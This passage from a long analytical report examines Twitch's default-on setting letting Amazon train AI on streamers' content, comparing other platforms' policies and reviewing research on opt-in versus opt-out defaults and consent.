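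The Next Web called a default chosen because users would refuse it "the textbook definition of a dark pattern", a design that steers people into something they would not otherwise choose. That fairly describes the reasoning Minton gave. It describes the switch itself less well, because Twitch announced it publicly and streamers can turn it off without giving a reason, though many won't know about it.

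When a viewer asked why Twitch hadn't emailed people, Kish said that not everyone reads their emails, according to The Next Web. That is true, but an email would still have reached some streamers who don't follow Twitch's support account on X. A company has more reason to use every channel it has when it counts everyone who misses the news as having agreed.

### Other companies scrape Twitch anyway

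Minton and Kish said repeatedly that Amazon is not the only company interested in Twitch. Minton estimated that 10 to 25 companies are building the largest language models. He called it "a pretty reasonable assumption" that they train on almost any available content, "whether permitted or not", but said he did not know this conclusively. He added that if a model had learned from someone's VOD, that model might not have been Amazon's.

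He is probably right that others take the material, since anyone can watch and record a public stream. Opting out on Twitch does not protect a streamer from outside developers.

The fact that other companies scrape streamers' content to train AI is a poor reason for Amazon to train on it too. Streamers can't stop a company they have never heard of, but Amazon can choose not to use their content, as the switch shows. Unlike a scraper, Amazon also has a subsidiary that has a contract with every streamer and makes them certain promises about their data. Someone in chat asked why Twitch was not helping streamers fight the practice if it was so common, but Aftermath quoted no reply. YouTube tells creators that its terms prohibit unauthorised downloads and scraping, although this only helps if YouTube enforces those terms.

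Some YouTube creators say that Amazon is itself one of the scrapers. Creative Collaboration's *YouTubers sue Amazon for allegedly scraping their videos to train Nova Reel* (2026) identifies the plaintiffs in the April lawsuit in Seattle as the company that makes H3H3 Productions, a solo golf presenter and a golf channel. If they are right, Amazon has contributed to the situation that Minton described as beyond Twitch's control.

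In June, Clancy had said that scraping by AI labs had not been a major threat. He may have meant a threat to Twitch's business rather than to streamers' control of their work. Even so, in August Twitch made scraping a large part of its case for letting Amazon train AI on Twitch content.

### Resale and discoverability

"We do not resell the data to other companies that are training models," Minton said. He added that Twitch was not making money by selling people's data.

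There is no evidence against this assurance, but few streamers were complaining about such sales. They were objecting to Amazon's own use of their content. Amazon can profit from that use without selling the recordings, because it sells access to its models through its cloud service. Minton doesn't know what Amazon has done with the content, so he can vouch for Twitch's sales much better than for Amazon's. The licence in Twitch's Terms would allow Twitch to pass its rights on to other companies, so his assurance describes current practice and does not bind Twitch in future.

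He was better placed to answer when streamers asked whether Twitch would hide their channels if they opted out, because that question concerns Twitch's own recommendation system. According to Engadget, he said the setting has "zero impact on your ability to be discovered on Twitch".

Streamers could check this by comparing their audience before and after they opt out. The comparison would probably reveal a severe penalty but not a small one, because viewer numbers vary nightly for many other reasons. Nothing so far suggests a penalty exists. Of Minton's statements that evening, this one was probably the most useful to streamers, because it removed a reason to leave the setting on.

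### Is the default standard practice?

Kish called AI training on users' content "industry standard". Minton said that "almost every service in the world is on by default" and that Twitch was "unique and different" because it let people refuse. According to Net Influencer, Kish cited Meta as a precedent because it trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram content.

How Twitch compares with other platforms depends on who is training the AI. YouTube has one policy for training by Google, its owner, and another for training by outside companies. Roblox treats old work, new work and free items in its store differently.

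| Content and who trains on it | Default | How to refuse | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch channels, by Amazon | On | A switch for each account | None offered |
| YouTube videos, by Google | On, for a "subset" of videos | No opt-out | None reported |
| YouTube videos, by outside companies | Off | Nothing to do | YouTube arranges none |
| Public Facebook and Instagram posts, by Meta | On | No opt-out; Minton said that making an account private stops it | None reported |
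| Roblox games and avatar items from before 10 July 2024, by Roblox | Off | Nothing to do | None announced |
| Roblox games and avatar items since then, by Roblox | On | A switch for each item, or one default for all new work | None announced |
| Free models, meshes and images in Roblox's store, by Roblox | On | Creators had to remove them by September 2024 | None announced |

The rows on Google's and Meta's own training are based on an August 2026 report by Engadget. The Roblox rows are based on a 2024 company announcement, and Roblox may have changed its rules since.

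The closest comparison to Amazon's use of Twitch is Google's use of YouTube, which Google owns. Google has confirmed that it uses some YouTube videos to train Gemini, its general AI model, and Veo 3, which generates video. Engadget reported that YouTube doesn't make clear to channel owners when their videos are used and gives them no way to refuse. Twitch streamers can refuse, so Minton has a point on this comparison.

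YouTube is much stricter with outside companies, which may train on a video only if its creator has opted in. YouTube warns that it can't control what those companies do afterwards, and it doesn't arrange payment. The rule shows that a large video platform can run an opt-in system, although Google doesn't apply it to itself. Twitch has no equivalent, and doesn't need one if Minton is right that it doesn't supply content to outside developers.

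Engadget wrote that Meta trains on Facebook and Instagram posts, including live streams, without an opt-out, but this probably describes the United States better than Europe. The Next Web noted that in 2024 Meta had to pause a European approach, which the site called identical to Twitch's, before regulators let it resume. That implies Europeans could object. It also means Kish chose a precedent that had already run into trouble with regulators.

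Gamble recalled in *Twitch Will Train on Creator Content for Amazon's Generative AI Models* that LinkedIn also automatically opted all its users into AI training a few years ago, and "that didn't go well either".

Roblox is the clearest example of another platform that let creators opt out of AI training. It did so two years before Twitch and introduced the change more carefully. Roblox left out existing games and avatar items unless their creators chose to include them. It announced the policy in July 2024 and promised not to collect or train on anything shared under it until September, which gave people two months to decide. If someone later changed their mind, Roblox said it would remove their work from its raw data within 30 days and apply the change in its next model, which it would build at least once a year. Twitch included old recordings from the first day and has published no such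 timetable.

Roblox gave creators less control over free items in its store, which it included in training with no way to opt out. It reasoned that creators had already shared these items with everyone. One developer took down all of their free work in response. Another thought the rule was honest, because other people had copied and altered free items so often that no opt-out could have kept them out of training.

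Neither Minton nor Kish seems to have described the rules at TikTok or Kick, two obvious alternatives for a Twitch streamer, and Engadget and Net Influencer left both platforms out of their comparisons. Kish said that AI training was happening "on livestreaming communities across the space", but she offered no evidence for TikTok or Kick. Bussey, also making an informed guess, agreed that it is likely the norm across creator platforms, "whether we know it or not".

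The executives were therefore right that large platforms commonly train their own models on users' content by default, but wrong to suggest that no other company lets users opt out. Nor does the fact that the default is common show that users have accepted it. Roblox's developers complained about it in much the same words that Twitch's streamers used two years later.

### Would leaving Twitch help?

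A viewer asked about streamers who might lose money if their audiences left Twitch over AI. Kish replied that "going other places won't absolve you of this", since other sites do it too. The reply didn't address the streamers' loss of income, which would occur whether or not the departing viewers ended up on a site with better rules.

As advice to streamers, her answer holds for YouTube. A streamer whose only concern is training by the platform's owner would do better to stay on Twitch and opt out than to move to YouTube, because Twitch's opt-out works, as far as anyone knows, and Google doesn't offer one. Facebook would be no better for an American streamer. Whether her advice holds for Kick and TikTok depends on rules she did not discuss.

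Others would leave to put pressure on Twitch. That can work even if the next site is no better, because Twitch still loses their subscription and advertising revenue.

### Their own choices

Kish told viewers that she had opted out on her own channel because she knew members of her community would disapprove if she didn't. Minton said he would probably keep the setting on if he were a streamer. He cited a recent survey in which more than half of adults said they used AI every day, and he acknowledged that anxiety and anger about AI were as high as ever. He also admitted, "I live in a bubble that is not your reality." He said Twitch was betting that the industry would address people's concerns over time, as it had with earlier technologies.

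The survey doesn't support his choice very well, because many people who use a chatbot every day might still refuse to let Amazon train on their voice. Kish's reason is more relevant to someone who streams for a living, since it concerns how an audience will react. She said only that her viewers would mind, not that the training was harmful.

Viewers can't check what a streamer has chosen, however. Aftermath reported that Twitch has no plans to label channels by their setting, even though the setting also covers viewers' chat messages. On YouTube, anyone with the technical skill can use a public data service to look up whether a video is available for outside AI training. A Twitch viewer who wants to avoid chatting on opted-in channels has to rely on what the streamer says.

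## What streamers object to

### Zach Bussey in Tom's Guide

Tom's Guide interviewed the streamer Zach Bussey for its article of 13 August 2026. Bussey streams on Twitch and writes TOS.gg, a free weekly newsletter about livestreaming. Bussey (2025) put its readership at more than 4,000 creators. Several news outlets relied on his posts in covering the AI setting, so he is a source for the story as well as a critic.

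The headline quotes Bussey as saying that the change "feels much more like Amazon forcing the issue on them". Bussey meant that Amazon had imposed the policy on Twitch, a subsidiary that depends on Amazon's money, though the line on its own sounds like a complaint about how Amazon treated streamers.

His own objection, which he raises later in the interview, is about what AI models produce, so it would apply even if Amazon had asked every streamer for permission. He thinks AI content is average at best. He said platforms have benefited from beginners who became very good over years of practice. If AI content floods a platform while those people are still learning, they may never find the audience that would keep them going.

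Bussey doesn't expect AI to replace streamers, though. He thinks people who can no longer trust recorded video will turn to live broadcasts as "the last reliable digital human experience". He also called for more transparency and better regulation.

### Consent

Most of the angry posts from the first two days were about the training being on by default. Parrish (2026) collected several in *Streamers Are Telling Twitch How Much They Hate That Generative AI Training*. AazorX wrote on Bluesky that Twitch knew no one wanted the training and would rather "hope that some people forget to opt out". Jowol, who posts as PorcelainMaid, told Twitch, "On by default is malicious of you".

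People who like AI can object to the default too. A writer at The Outerhaven, a gaming site, called AI "an extremely useful tool" when people use it properly, but objected to a company taking someone's work and voice without asking first.

Twitch answers that streamers can opt out, which Google doesn't allow on YouTube. Tubefilter's *If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in* (2026) pointed out in Twitch's favour that it deletes recordings of broadcasts after 60 days at most. A streamer who opted out right away would therefore have exposed up to two months of video, while a YouTube channel may hold many years of it. But this assumes that Amazon hadn't copied anything earlier, which Minton couldn't confirm. The setting also covers clips and highlights, which aren't subject to the 60-day limit.

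The opt-out is a reasonable answer to people who know about it, but it doesn't help those who forget to use it or never hear of it. AazorX was complaining mainly on their behalf, since anyone who posts about the setting can turn it off.

### Payment

Bussey and Velasco both suggested that Amazon should offer something in return for the content. Amazon, which owns Twitch, could argue that it already offers free video hosting, but streamers help pay for that hosting because Twitch keeps part of their subscription and advertising income. More importantly, streamers who opt out of AI training get the same service as everyone else, so Twitch isn't making training a condition of using the site.

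Equal payments to streamers would be tiny. If Amazon divided $10 million, for example, among the 3.2 million people who stream live each month by the complaint's lower estimate, each would get about $3. Paying by the hour would give full-time streamers much more and occasional streamers almost nothing, so a fee might matter to people who stream for a living but would make little difference to most account holders.

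### Competition from AI

Dan Clancy argued in June that live video keeps humans at the centre, which answers part of the worry about competition. Mc Gillion (2026) reported in *Twitch CEO says AI can assist streamers, not replace them* that Clancy contrasted livestreams with social media feeds. Bussey predicts much the same about live video.

The best-known AI streamer, Neuro-sama, is an animated character voiced and controlled by software, and it has a large following. But Herrera described AI channels as a tiny fraction of those on Twitch. Viewers who come to watch a particular person, and for the chance of a reply from them, can't get the same thing from a model.

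Clancy's argument is weaker for people whose work isn't live. A streamer who pays an artist for emotes or an editor to cut clips mostly cares about the finished picture or video. A model that makes an acceptable emote in a few seconds competes directly with the artist. Many of these artists stream on Twitch while they draw, so Amazon could train a model on hours of footage of them working as well as on the finished art.

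### Voices and faces

Net Influencer wrote that Twitch raises particular concern because streamers often broadcast their voices and likenesses for many hours a week. A voice is harder to change than a username. Even VTubers such as PorcelainMaid, who perform as animated characters and may never show their faces, usually speak in their own voices.

It is fair to reply that streamers choose to broadcast to the public, and that Twitch's own example of training is a captioning model, which doesn't produce a voice. There is also no particular reason a speech generator trained on thousands of people would sound like one of them unless somebody directs it to.

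But the setting also allows Amazon to train models that generate audio and video, and imitation is a more realistic worry with those. Some streamers might gladly help improve captions for deaf viewers but refuse to help train models that generate synthetic voices and faces. Because Twitch offers only one switch, they have to accept both uses or neither. Twitch could have met much of the objection by offering a separate switch for each.

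### Guests and chatters

A streamer's opt-out doesn't cover what they type in another person's chat or, it seems, what they say as a guest on camera. When someone on the Patch Notes stream asked about broadcasts that include people who have opted out, Minton called it "a good question" but had no answer, according to *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI* (Hawkins, 2026).

Twitch won't show viewers which channels have opted out, so streamers began labeling their own. They added tags such as "AIOptedOut", "NoAI" and "NoGenAI", which viewers can use to find channels where they are willing to chat. Aftermath's *Twitch Won’t Label Which Streams Are And Aren't Using AI* named Chris "Sacriel" Ball, a well-known streamer, among those using "NoGenAI". A streamer called Shania also put a banner on her profile and wrote that it "gets people talking".

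The tags are accurate only if streamers are honest and the switch works. Some users reported that their setting had switched back on by itself, so a streamer could display "AIOptedOut" in good faith while Amazon was free to use the channel.

Having one rule for each channel is simple, and Twitch could argue that the host should decide what happens to a broadcast. That argument is more persuasive for video than for chat. Every chat message appears next to its sender's username, so Twitch could let Amazon use a message only if both the sender and the channel owner had left training on. To do the same for guests on camera, Twitch would have to recognise their faces or voices, which would create another privacy problem. It could instead let hosts exclude individual broadcasts from training.

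### How Twitch announced the setting

Twitch's post on X, which began "We’ve added a setting that lets you opt out", presented the change as a new choice, but streamers did not see it that way, according to tbreak's *Twitch Admits Nobody Would Opt In to AI Training*. Drunklockholmes, a streamer who joined the tagging campaign, wrote that "Deception and hiding things like this is a company's whole MO".

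Whether Twitch's description was fair depends on whether Amazon was already training models on streams. If it was, the switch gave streamers a control they had lacked, and their main grievance should be that nobody had told them earlier. If it wasn't, Twitch announced a new use of their content by telling them how to avoid it. The executives' answers don't settle which is true.

The accusation that Twitch hid what it was doing goes too far, at least for 12 August. Twitch published instructions for turning the setting off, and two senior employees spent about an hour answering hostile questions in public. But only about 3,000 people watched the Patch Notes stream, according to tbreak, on a site that millions use to broadcast each month. Hawkins noted that some users thought Twitch's failure to email them might be illegal, and PC Gamer's *Twitch hit with class-action lawsuit over Amazon AI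 training* reported that the plaintiffs also object to the lack of notice.

### The vote on UserVoice

Streamers rallied behind a request that predates the setting. Aftermath's *Amazon Wants To Use Twitch Streams To Train AI* traced it to May 2026 and gave its title as "Make all AI features optional, and opt-out by default". Parrish pointed out that its author meant opt-in. The author asked for "the choice whether to use AI or not on our channels", so the request also covers features such as automatic summaries.

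The request had about 13,000 votes before the Patch Notes stream began on 12 August. Engadget put it at nearly 14,000 within hours of the announcement, and Parrish counted 15,714 the next day, a rise of roughly 2,700 in little more than a day. The real rise was probably larger, because Aftermath said the total was already growing rapidly when it reported the 13,000. The request had been open for months, though Engadget wrote as if all of its votes had come in since the announcement.

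Minton and Kish knew about the request. When viewers raised it, Kish said, "There's no misunderstanding," according to Aftermath, and Minton said Twitch heard them "loud and clear".

These votes are good evidence that thousands of people cared enough to act. The request also received far more votes than any other on the forum, where other popular suggestions had about 250 each, according to Tubefilter.

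The votes don't measure what share of streamers object. Streamers were sharing the link with others who were already angry, and a request forum counts only people who support a request. Even if all 15,714 voters were active streamers, they would make up only about 0.5% of the 3.2 million total. The rest can't be assumed to be content with the policy, because many have probably never opened the forum.

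The number of people who turned the setting off would be better evidence, because it would include streamers who never post or vote. Kish told viewers that this number would help her team show that "our community is not receptive of AI in any form". Twitch does not seem to have published the number. Amazon would find a high number hard to dismiss, but a low one could mean that streamers accept the training or don't know about it.

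### Threats to leave

Engadget reported that some users threatened to leave Twitch, but the coverage does not name any established streamer who left because of the setting. Tubefilter reported around late September that Twitch's viewership was higher than a year earlier. That makes a mass departure of viewers unlikely, though several hundred small channels could close without affecting the total.

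The number of active streamers would be a more direct measure, but in May it was already at its lowest since 2020, so a further fall after August would not show that AI was the cause. Even furious streamers have a strong reason to stay on Twitch, because their subscribers may not follow them to another site.

### People who don't mind

Streamers who publicly defend the setting are hard to find. Minton said he would probably leave it on if he streamed, but he runs Twitch's products. Kish told viewers, "I don't expect anyone to react to this favorably."

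GamingHQ (2026) reported that some people welcomed another AI feature on Twitch, automatic stream summaries, because newcomers could catch up without asking what they had missed. Those people can see the benefit of the summaries, while someone who leaves the training setting on may never notice any benefit.

Many streamers may not object, despite the lack of defenders. Those who are happy with the default have nothing to change and little reason to post. Saying so publicly could also annoy their viewers, as Kish expected of hers.

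### Earlier disputes over AI on Twitch

Twitch users had been complaining about AI for at least 20 months before the training setting appeared. On 6 December 2024, Twitch introduced CatintheChat, an emote of an orange kitten in a Santa hat that streamers could unlock by broadcasting together for 15 minutes. Tubefilter noted its mismatched eyes and misplaced whiskers, which looked AI-generated. LeeandLie, a VTuber, accused Twitch of insulting the "thousands of artists on your platform". PirateSoftware, a streamer and game developer, said a contest would have been better. Twitch had not said whether AI made the emote, and kept it available despite the complaints.

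By November 2025, Twitch was testing a tool that finds entertaining moments in a stream and turns them into clips. PirateSoftware called the results "auto-slop garbage", according to *Twitch responds to worries that AI clipper will just be “slop”*. Minton agreed that "slop is bad", but said that 75% of streamers had no clips after a stream and that AI could give them a starting point.

Twitch then announced automatic summaries at its Rotterdam convention in May 2026. Gaming Careers' *Issue #227* reported that streamers objected almost immediately. Some didn't want AI to process their broadcasts at all, and others thought it would misunderstand jokes and misrepresent what had happened. The most common request was to make the summaries opt-in. The UserVoice request dates from the same month, which may explain why it covers all AI features. Twitch kept the summaries and automatic clips, but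 by August streamers could turn both off.

On 11 September, after the August protest, Bussey reported that Twitch was testing another AI tool, a "stream coach" that reviews each broadcast and suggests improvements. Parrish (2026) noted in *Twitch Plans To Shove More AI Down Creators’ Throats* that Twitch had not confirmed the test, which seemed to involve only a few users. The streamer Rachel Mae wrote that she already got feedback by talking to her viewers.

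Streamers can see a clip or summary and complain if it is bad, but training leaves nothing visible on their channels. Amazon could train on a streamer's content for years without the streamer noticing, so objections to training depend much more on what Twitch and Amazon choose to disclose.

Twitch has also turned on a machine learning tool by default to address a problem that streamers had asked it to fix. On 1 September 2021, a group of streamers stopped broadcasting for a day to protest "hate raids", in which automated accounts flood a chat with abuse. Twitch first let streamers require phone verification from people in chat. PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on by default* reported that Twitch then introduced a tool to detect banned users who return under new names. That tool helped streamers on their own channels, whereas any benefit from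 training Amazon's models goes mainly to Amazon.

### Protests that changed Twitch's policy

The best-known protest to change Twitch's policy was about gambling. Fortune (2022) reported that on 17 September 2022, the streamer Abraham "Sliker" Mohammed admitted he had scammed other creators out of about $200,000 to fund a gambling addiction. The next day, Imane Anys, who streams as Pokimane and was among the site's most-watched streamers, discussed a strike with other popular streamers. They considered striking over the Christmas holidays, a peak time for advertising sales, which Anys said would "hurt the most."

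Twitch announced a partial ban on 20 September. From 18 October, streamers could no longer show slots, roulette or dice sites that lacked a licence in the United States or another country with sufficient consumer protection. Poker and sports betting were still allowed (Gordon, 2022, *Popular Twitch streamers threatened to strike if the video site didn’t ban gambling*). Devin Nash, one of the streamers who had discussed the strike, said the ban left too much gambling on the site. Twitch had told Bloomberg in August that it was studying the issue, so the protest may have sped up a decision that was already coming.

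In June 2023, Twitch published rules restricting how streamers could show sponsors' advertising, including a limit on the size of logos. MrBeast, YouTube's biggest star, joined the revolt against the rules, according to a Fortune headline on 7 June. Twitch withdrew them within about a day.

Twitch has refused a more popular request before. In 2022, nearly 23,000 users asked it to give every streamer 70% of subscription revenue, compared with 15,714 for the AI request. Minton, who then ran monetization, refused, saying this was not viable in the long term. He also said Amazon expected Twitch to support itself, Fortune reported.

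Twitch has sometimes given in to streamers on smaller matters. In November 2025, it paused notifications warning viewers that they were about to lose a "watch streak", after streamers complained. It had also dropped an option to give away up to 1,000 subscriptions at once, because streamers feared that viewers would later reverse the payments. But according to the gaming site UpdateGamers, Twitch announced a similar feature in Rotterdam in 2026.

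The protests over gambling and branded content had advantages that the AI protest lacks. Some of Twitch's most popular streamers threatened to stop streaming over gambling, at a time when their absence would have cost the site advertising money. The branded content rules threatened streamers' income, so even those with no interest in platform politics had a reason to object. In August 2026, the AI protest consisted mainly of posts, tags and votes, and no comparable group of stars seems to have threatened to stop streaming.

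Twitch also had more freedom to reverse its earlier gambling and sponsorship rules, because it wrote them itself, while the AI training is Amazon's programme. If Bussey is right that Amazon forced the policy through, streamers would have to put pressure on Amazon, and Twitch is a small part of its business.

The opt-out may have weakened the protest. Streamers could not exempt themselves from the sponsorship rules, so they all needed Twitch to withdraw those rules. By contrast, a streamer can opt out of AI training in a minute and keep working. They may still object to the default, but they have much less reason to give up a month's income over it.

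## What surveys and experiments show about defaults and consent

Mike Minton predicted that nobody would opt in, and streamers replied that someone who does nothing hasn't agreed to anything. Twitch has not published how many people turned the setting off, and no outside researcher seems to have measured it. But there is good evidence on other defaults, including tick boxes in cookie notices and tracking settings on iPhones.

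### Experiments on defaults

In a typical experiment, researchers offer two groups the same choice, but one group has to tick a box to accept and the other has to tick a box to refuse. The two groups usually accept at different rates, so preferences alone don't explain their choices.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The choices included green electricity, flu vaccination and end-of-life care. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no choice, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. At that average, an option that 40% of people choose under opt-in would get about 67% under opt-out.

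The effect varied widely. Defaults clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 sets, made no clear difference in ten and reduced it in two. Chance explains very little of this variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular default, including Twitch's. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects, and in one 2018 study a donation default did not increase donation.

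### Cookie notices on a German website

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 82,890 people who were using a German shopping site for their own purposes between November 2018 and March 2019. One experiment compared nine notices, each seen by about 4,000 people, and two of these tested defaults. Both listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, and visitors had to press a button to submit their choice, but one notice had every box already ticked and the other left the optional boxes empty.

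Among visitors who either accepted everything or refused everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239 people) when the boxes were empty.

The researchers compared these results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to other sites. In those records, 98.84% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked and 5.59% when they were unticked. This was not a controlled experiment, because each site had chosen its own notice, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the German site's results were a fluke.

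Minton's prediction is probably close to the truth for an opt-in switch at the bottom of a settings page, which even willing streamers would rarely look for. The 0.16% figure seems to support this, and Utz and colleagues suggest that people who are more or less comfortable with cookies still won't make an effort to switch them on. The prediction would be much less convincing if Twitch asked each streamer directly. When another notice in the same experiment had equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined.

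The experiment also supports the streamers' reply. With most of the notices, the majority of visitors did nothing. In a short survey, 20 of the 49 respondents who had ignored the notice said they hadn't seen it. Others believed the site would set no cookies unless they clicked, so they thought doing nothing was a way of refusing.

Even people who clicked "Accept" weren't always happy with the cookies. Of 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise. The survey shows that people can click for quite different reasons, but it can't show how common each reason is, because only 110 people answered it, or 0.37% of those who had interacted with the notice or stayed on the site for more than 30 seconds.

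### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, an iPhone app could track a user's activity across other companies' apps unless the user turned on "Limit Ad Tracking" in the phone's settings. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires each app to ask permission first, using a standard message with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse it.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect of this change in 19 countries. Their data covered about 30 billion ad impressions a day, each an opportunity to show one ad. In the United States, the share of impressions on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which Apple's rule didn't affect, the share stayed at about 94%. The fall was smaller in most other countries, and smallest in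 Indonesia, at about 24 percentage points.

The old iPhone setting is the closest comparison to Twitch's switch, because people had to find it themselves. On 1 April 2021, 21% of American users had used it to stop tracking. A year later, 46% had blocked tracking in their settings, even though apps now had to ask permission. Kraft and colleagues suggest that people may have got tired of refusing one app after another. If so, the repeated requests led many people to change a setting they had previously left alone.

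Far fewer people used AdChoices, an older opt-out that the advertising industry runs. Cecere and Lemaire (2022) cite a 2020 study in which people who had opted out through AdChoices accounted for 0.23% of ad impressions. The opt-out rate for a setting that people have to look for can therefore range from almost zero to about a fifth.

Considerably more people agree when an app asks them directly. In the American data for March 2022, 36% of users who saw Apple's message allowed tracking. Adjust (2026), a company that sells measurement tools to app marketers, put the worldwide rate at 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. For games alone, Adjust's report *The gaming app insights report* (2026) gave 39% worldwide and 33% in North America. Adjust's customers benefit when people agree to tracking, but its North American figure is close to the independent US figure.

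These percentages leave out everyone who never saw the message. Flurry's *iOS 14 Opt-in Rate*, from the months after the launch, reports that about a quarter of users agreed in apps that showed the message, but only 11% to 15% did across all apps. Some apps never asked, and some people had blocked all requests in their settings. Twitch would face the same problem if it announced an opt-in programme and relied on streamers to notice it.

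About a third of people agree to tracking when an app asks, even though the message offers no money and plainly states what the app wants to do. This doesn't show whether a third of streamers would also let Amazon train AI on their voices.

### Why people stay with the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, people may take it as advice from whoever set it, and they may feel that they already have the default option and would lose something by giving it up.

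Changing Twitch's setting takes little effort for someone who knows about it. The visitors to the German website who wanted to refuse cookies were willing to make five or six extra clicks. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that defaults worked better when they were harder to change, though few of the experiments they reviewed had made changing them really difficult. Chile made it difficult to opt out of organ donation when it began to require a notarised statement.

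Implied advice matters more, since defaults had larger effects in studies where people were likely to see them as a recommendation. New employees, for example, may assume that their company chose a sensible pension plan for them. But people are less likely to follow a default if they distrust whoever set it. Minton told streamers in public that Twitch had chosen this default because they would otherwise refuse, so those who heard that are unlikely to see the setting as advice.

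Defaults also had a larger effect when people felt they already had what the default gave them, although this result was less robust. An employee who is already in a pension plan may feel that leaving it means losing a pension, but a streamer who turns off AI training gives up nothing they can see. Many streamers probably feel that they already had control over their recordings and that Twitch took some of it away, which would make them more likely to opt out.

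All three reasons are therefore fairly weak for streamers who know about the switch. Twitch's default probably works mainly because many streamers don't know about it, so emailing every account might change the opt-out rate more than moving the switch to a better place. Most experiments on defaults can't measure the effect of not knowing about a choice, because the researchers show every participant the choice.

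Jachimowicz and colleagues also hypothesize that defaults have less effect on people with strong feelings about a choice, but the studies they reviewed had not measured how strongly people felt. The hypothesis would explain why defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices. It would also mean that Twitch's default has little effect on artists and voice actors, who have often thought about AI already, and much more on someone who streams a game twice a month and has no firm opinion.

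### The UK consultation

The British government consulted on a similar default for copyright, proposing to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 (UK government, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It drew 11,520 responses (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026).

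About 10,000 people and organisations replied through the UK government's online form. Of these, 88% wanted developers to need specific permission in every case, 7% wanted no change in the law, and only 3% supported the government's opt-out plan, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Opt-out cop-out* (2026) reported that the government dropped its preference for the plan after the backlash.

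This is strong evidence that creators who follow the issue dislike opt-out rules, but weaker evidence about creators in general, because anyone could reply and campaigners had urged people to. The respondents also included AI developers, academics and lawyers. The UserVoice vote has the same weakness, though the British form at least let people choose the opt-out plan.

The consultation also asked what the law should be, not what respondents would do with their own work. Someone who wants developers to ask permission every time might still agree whenever asked politely or paid well. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of creators who would refuse to take part in AI training. A survey that put a specific request to a random sample of streamers would be much more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

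### Would payment make a difference?

Several of Twitch's critics thought that payment would persuade people to opt in. This is plausible, but the experiments on cookies and tracking don't test it, because they didn't offer participants anything. UK support for compulsory permission is consistent with the idea, since creators who can refuse can also ask for a fee, but it is also consistent with the opposite view, that many creators would refuse at any price.

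In advertising, permission can be worth a lot to the company that gets it. Kraft and colleagues found that American ad impressions sold for 51% more when advertisers could track the user. They estimated that the switch to opt-in cut app publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users by 21%. App publishers therefore had a reason to share some of the money with users who agreed to be tracked. Amazon may have a similar reason to pay streamers, but the value of one streamer's recordings to an AI model is much harder to calculate than the price of an ad.

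YouTube lets creators opt in to AI training by outside companies but arranges no payment, so the number who have opted in would give some evidence of how many agree without being paid. If an AI company then offered a fee to those who hadn't opted in, the number who accepted would show how much money matters. Twitch could test this more reliably by offering randomly chosen groups of streamers different amounts, including nothing, and counting how many in each group agreed.

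The size of the payment would matter too. Someone who objects to synthetic voices is unlikely to change their mind for the few dollars that an equal split might bring. Some people might find a very small offer more insulting than a request for a favour. A few thousand dollars for a large archive would be a serious offer to someone who streams for a living, but Amazon could hardly offer that much to millions of people.

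### An example with 1,000 streamers

The table shows how many of 1,000 streamers would have their content in Amazon's training data under each default if they behaved like the people in these studies.

| Source of the rates | Setting on by default | Setting off by default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking on Apple devices in the US, Kraft and colleagues | 730 | 180 | 550 |
| Cookie boxes on one German site, Utz and colleagues | 836 | 2 | 834 |
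| Cookie boxes on Cookiebot's customers' sites, Utz and colleagues | 988 | 56 | 932 |
| Average yes-or-no experiment, Jachimowicz and colleagues | Varies | Varies | About 270 |

At the Apple rates, 180 streamers would be in the data and 270 would be out under either rule. About 70 of those 270 correspond to children, whom Apple automatically excludes from tracking. Whether the remaining 550 were in the data would depend only on Twitch's default.

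This supports the streamers' claim that silence is not consent. Amazon would have 730 people in its data under the opt-out rule, but only about one in four of them would have opted in. The other 550 would have left the setting alone under either rule, so their inaction doesn't show whether they object, and neither Amazon nor its critics can count them as supporters.

The result also depends on how Twitch asks. If it showed all 1,000 streamers a message like Apple's, and they answered like North American mobile gamers, about 330 would agree. That is nearly twice as many as in the table's Apple row, which includes people who never saw a request.

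Twitch streamers are likely to opt out of AI training more often, and opt in less often, than people do with ad tracking. Many people regard ad tracking as a nuisance, whereas AI training involves a streamer's voice, face and work. Streamers also have audiences who may disapprove, as Mary Kish said of her own viewers.

Twitch's setting is also much less visible than a cookie notice, which would leave more people in the data. In the German experiment, ticked boxes counted as acceptance only if the visitor submitted them, but a Twitch streamer's content is included if they do nothing. On the other hand, nearly 85% of the German site's visitors normally left within ten seconds, while many streamers use Twitch for years and have more chances to hear about the setting from each other.

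The AdChoices rate is almost certainly too low for Twitch. At 0.23%, about 7,400 of the site's 3.2 million monthly streamers would have opted out, less than half the number of people who voted for the opt-in request. Some voters may only watch streams, but most of those who stream presumably also turned the setting off. At the old iPhone rate of 21%, about 670,000 streamers would have opted out. That is possible after so much publicity, but there is no direct evidence for it.

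Finally, the number of streamers who opt out does not determine how much material Amazon loses. The Apple figures count ad impressions, so heavy phone users count for more than light ones. The table counts every streamer equally, although a full-time streamer may broadcast 40 hours a week and an occasional one only two hours a month. Full-time streamers are probably more likely to have heard about the setting. If they opt out more often, Amazon could keep most of the accounts and still lose a large share of the video.

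## What is known about Amazon's models and their training data

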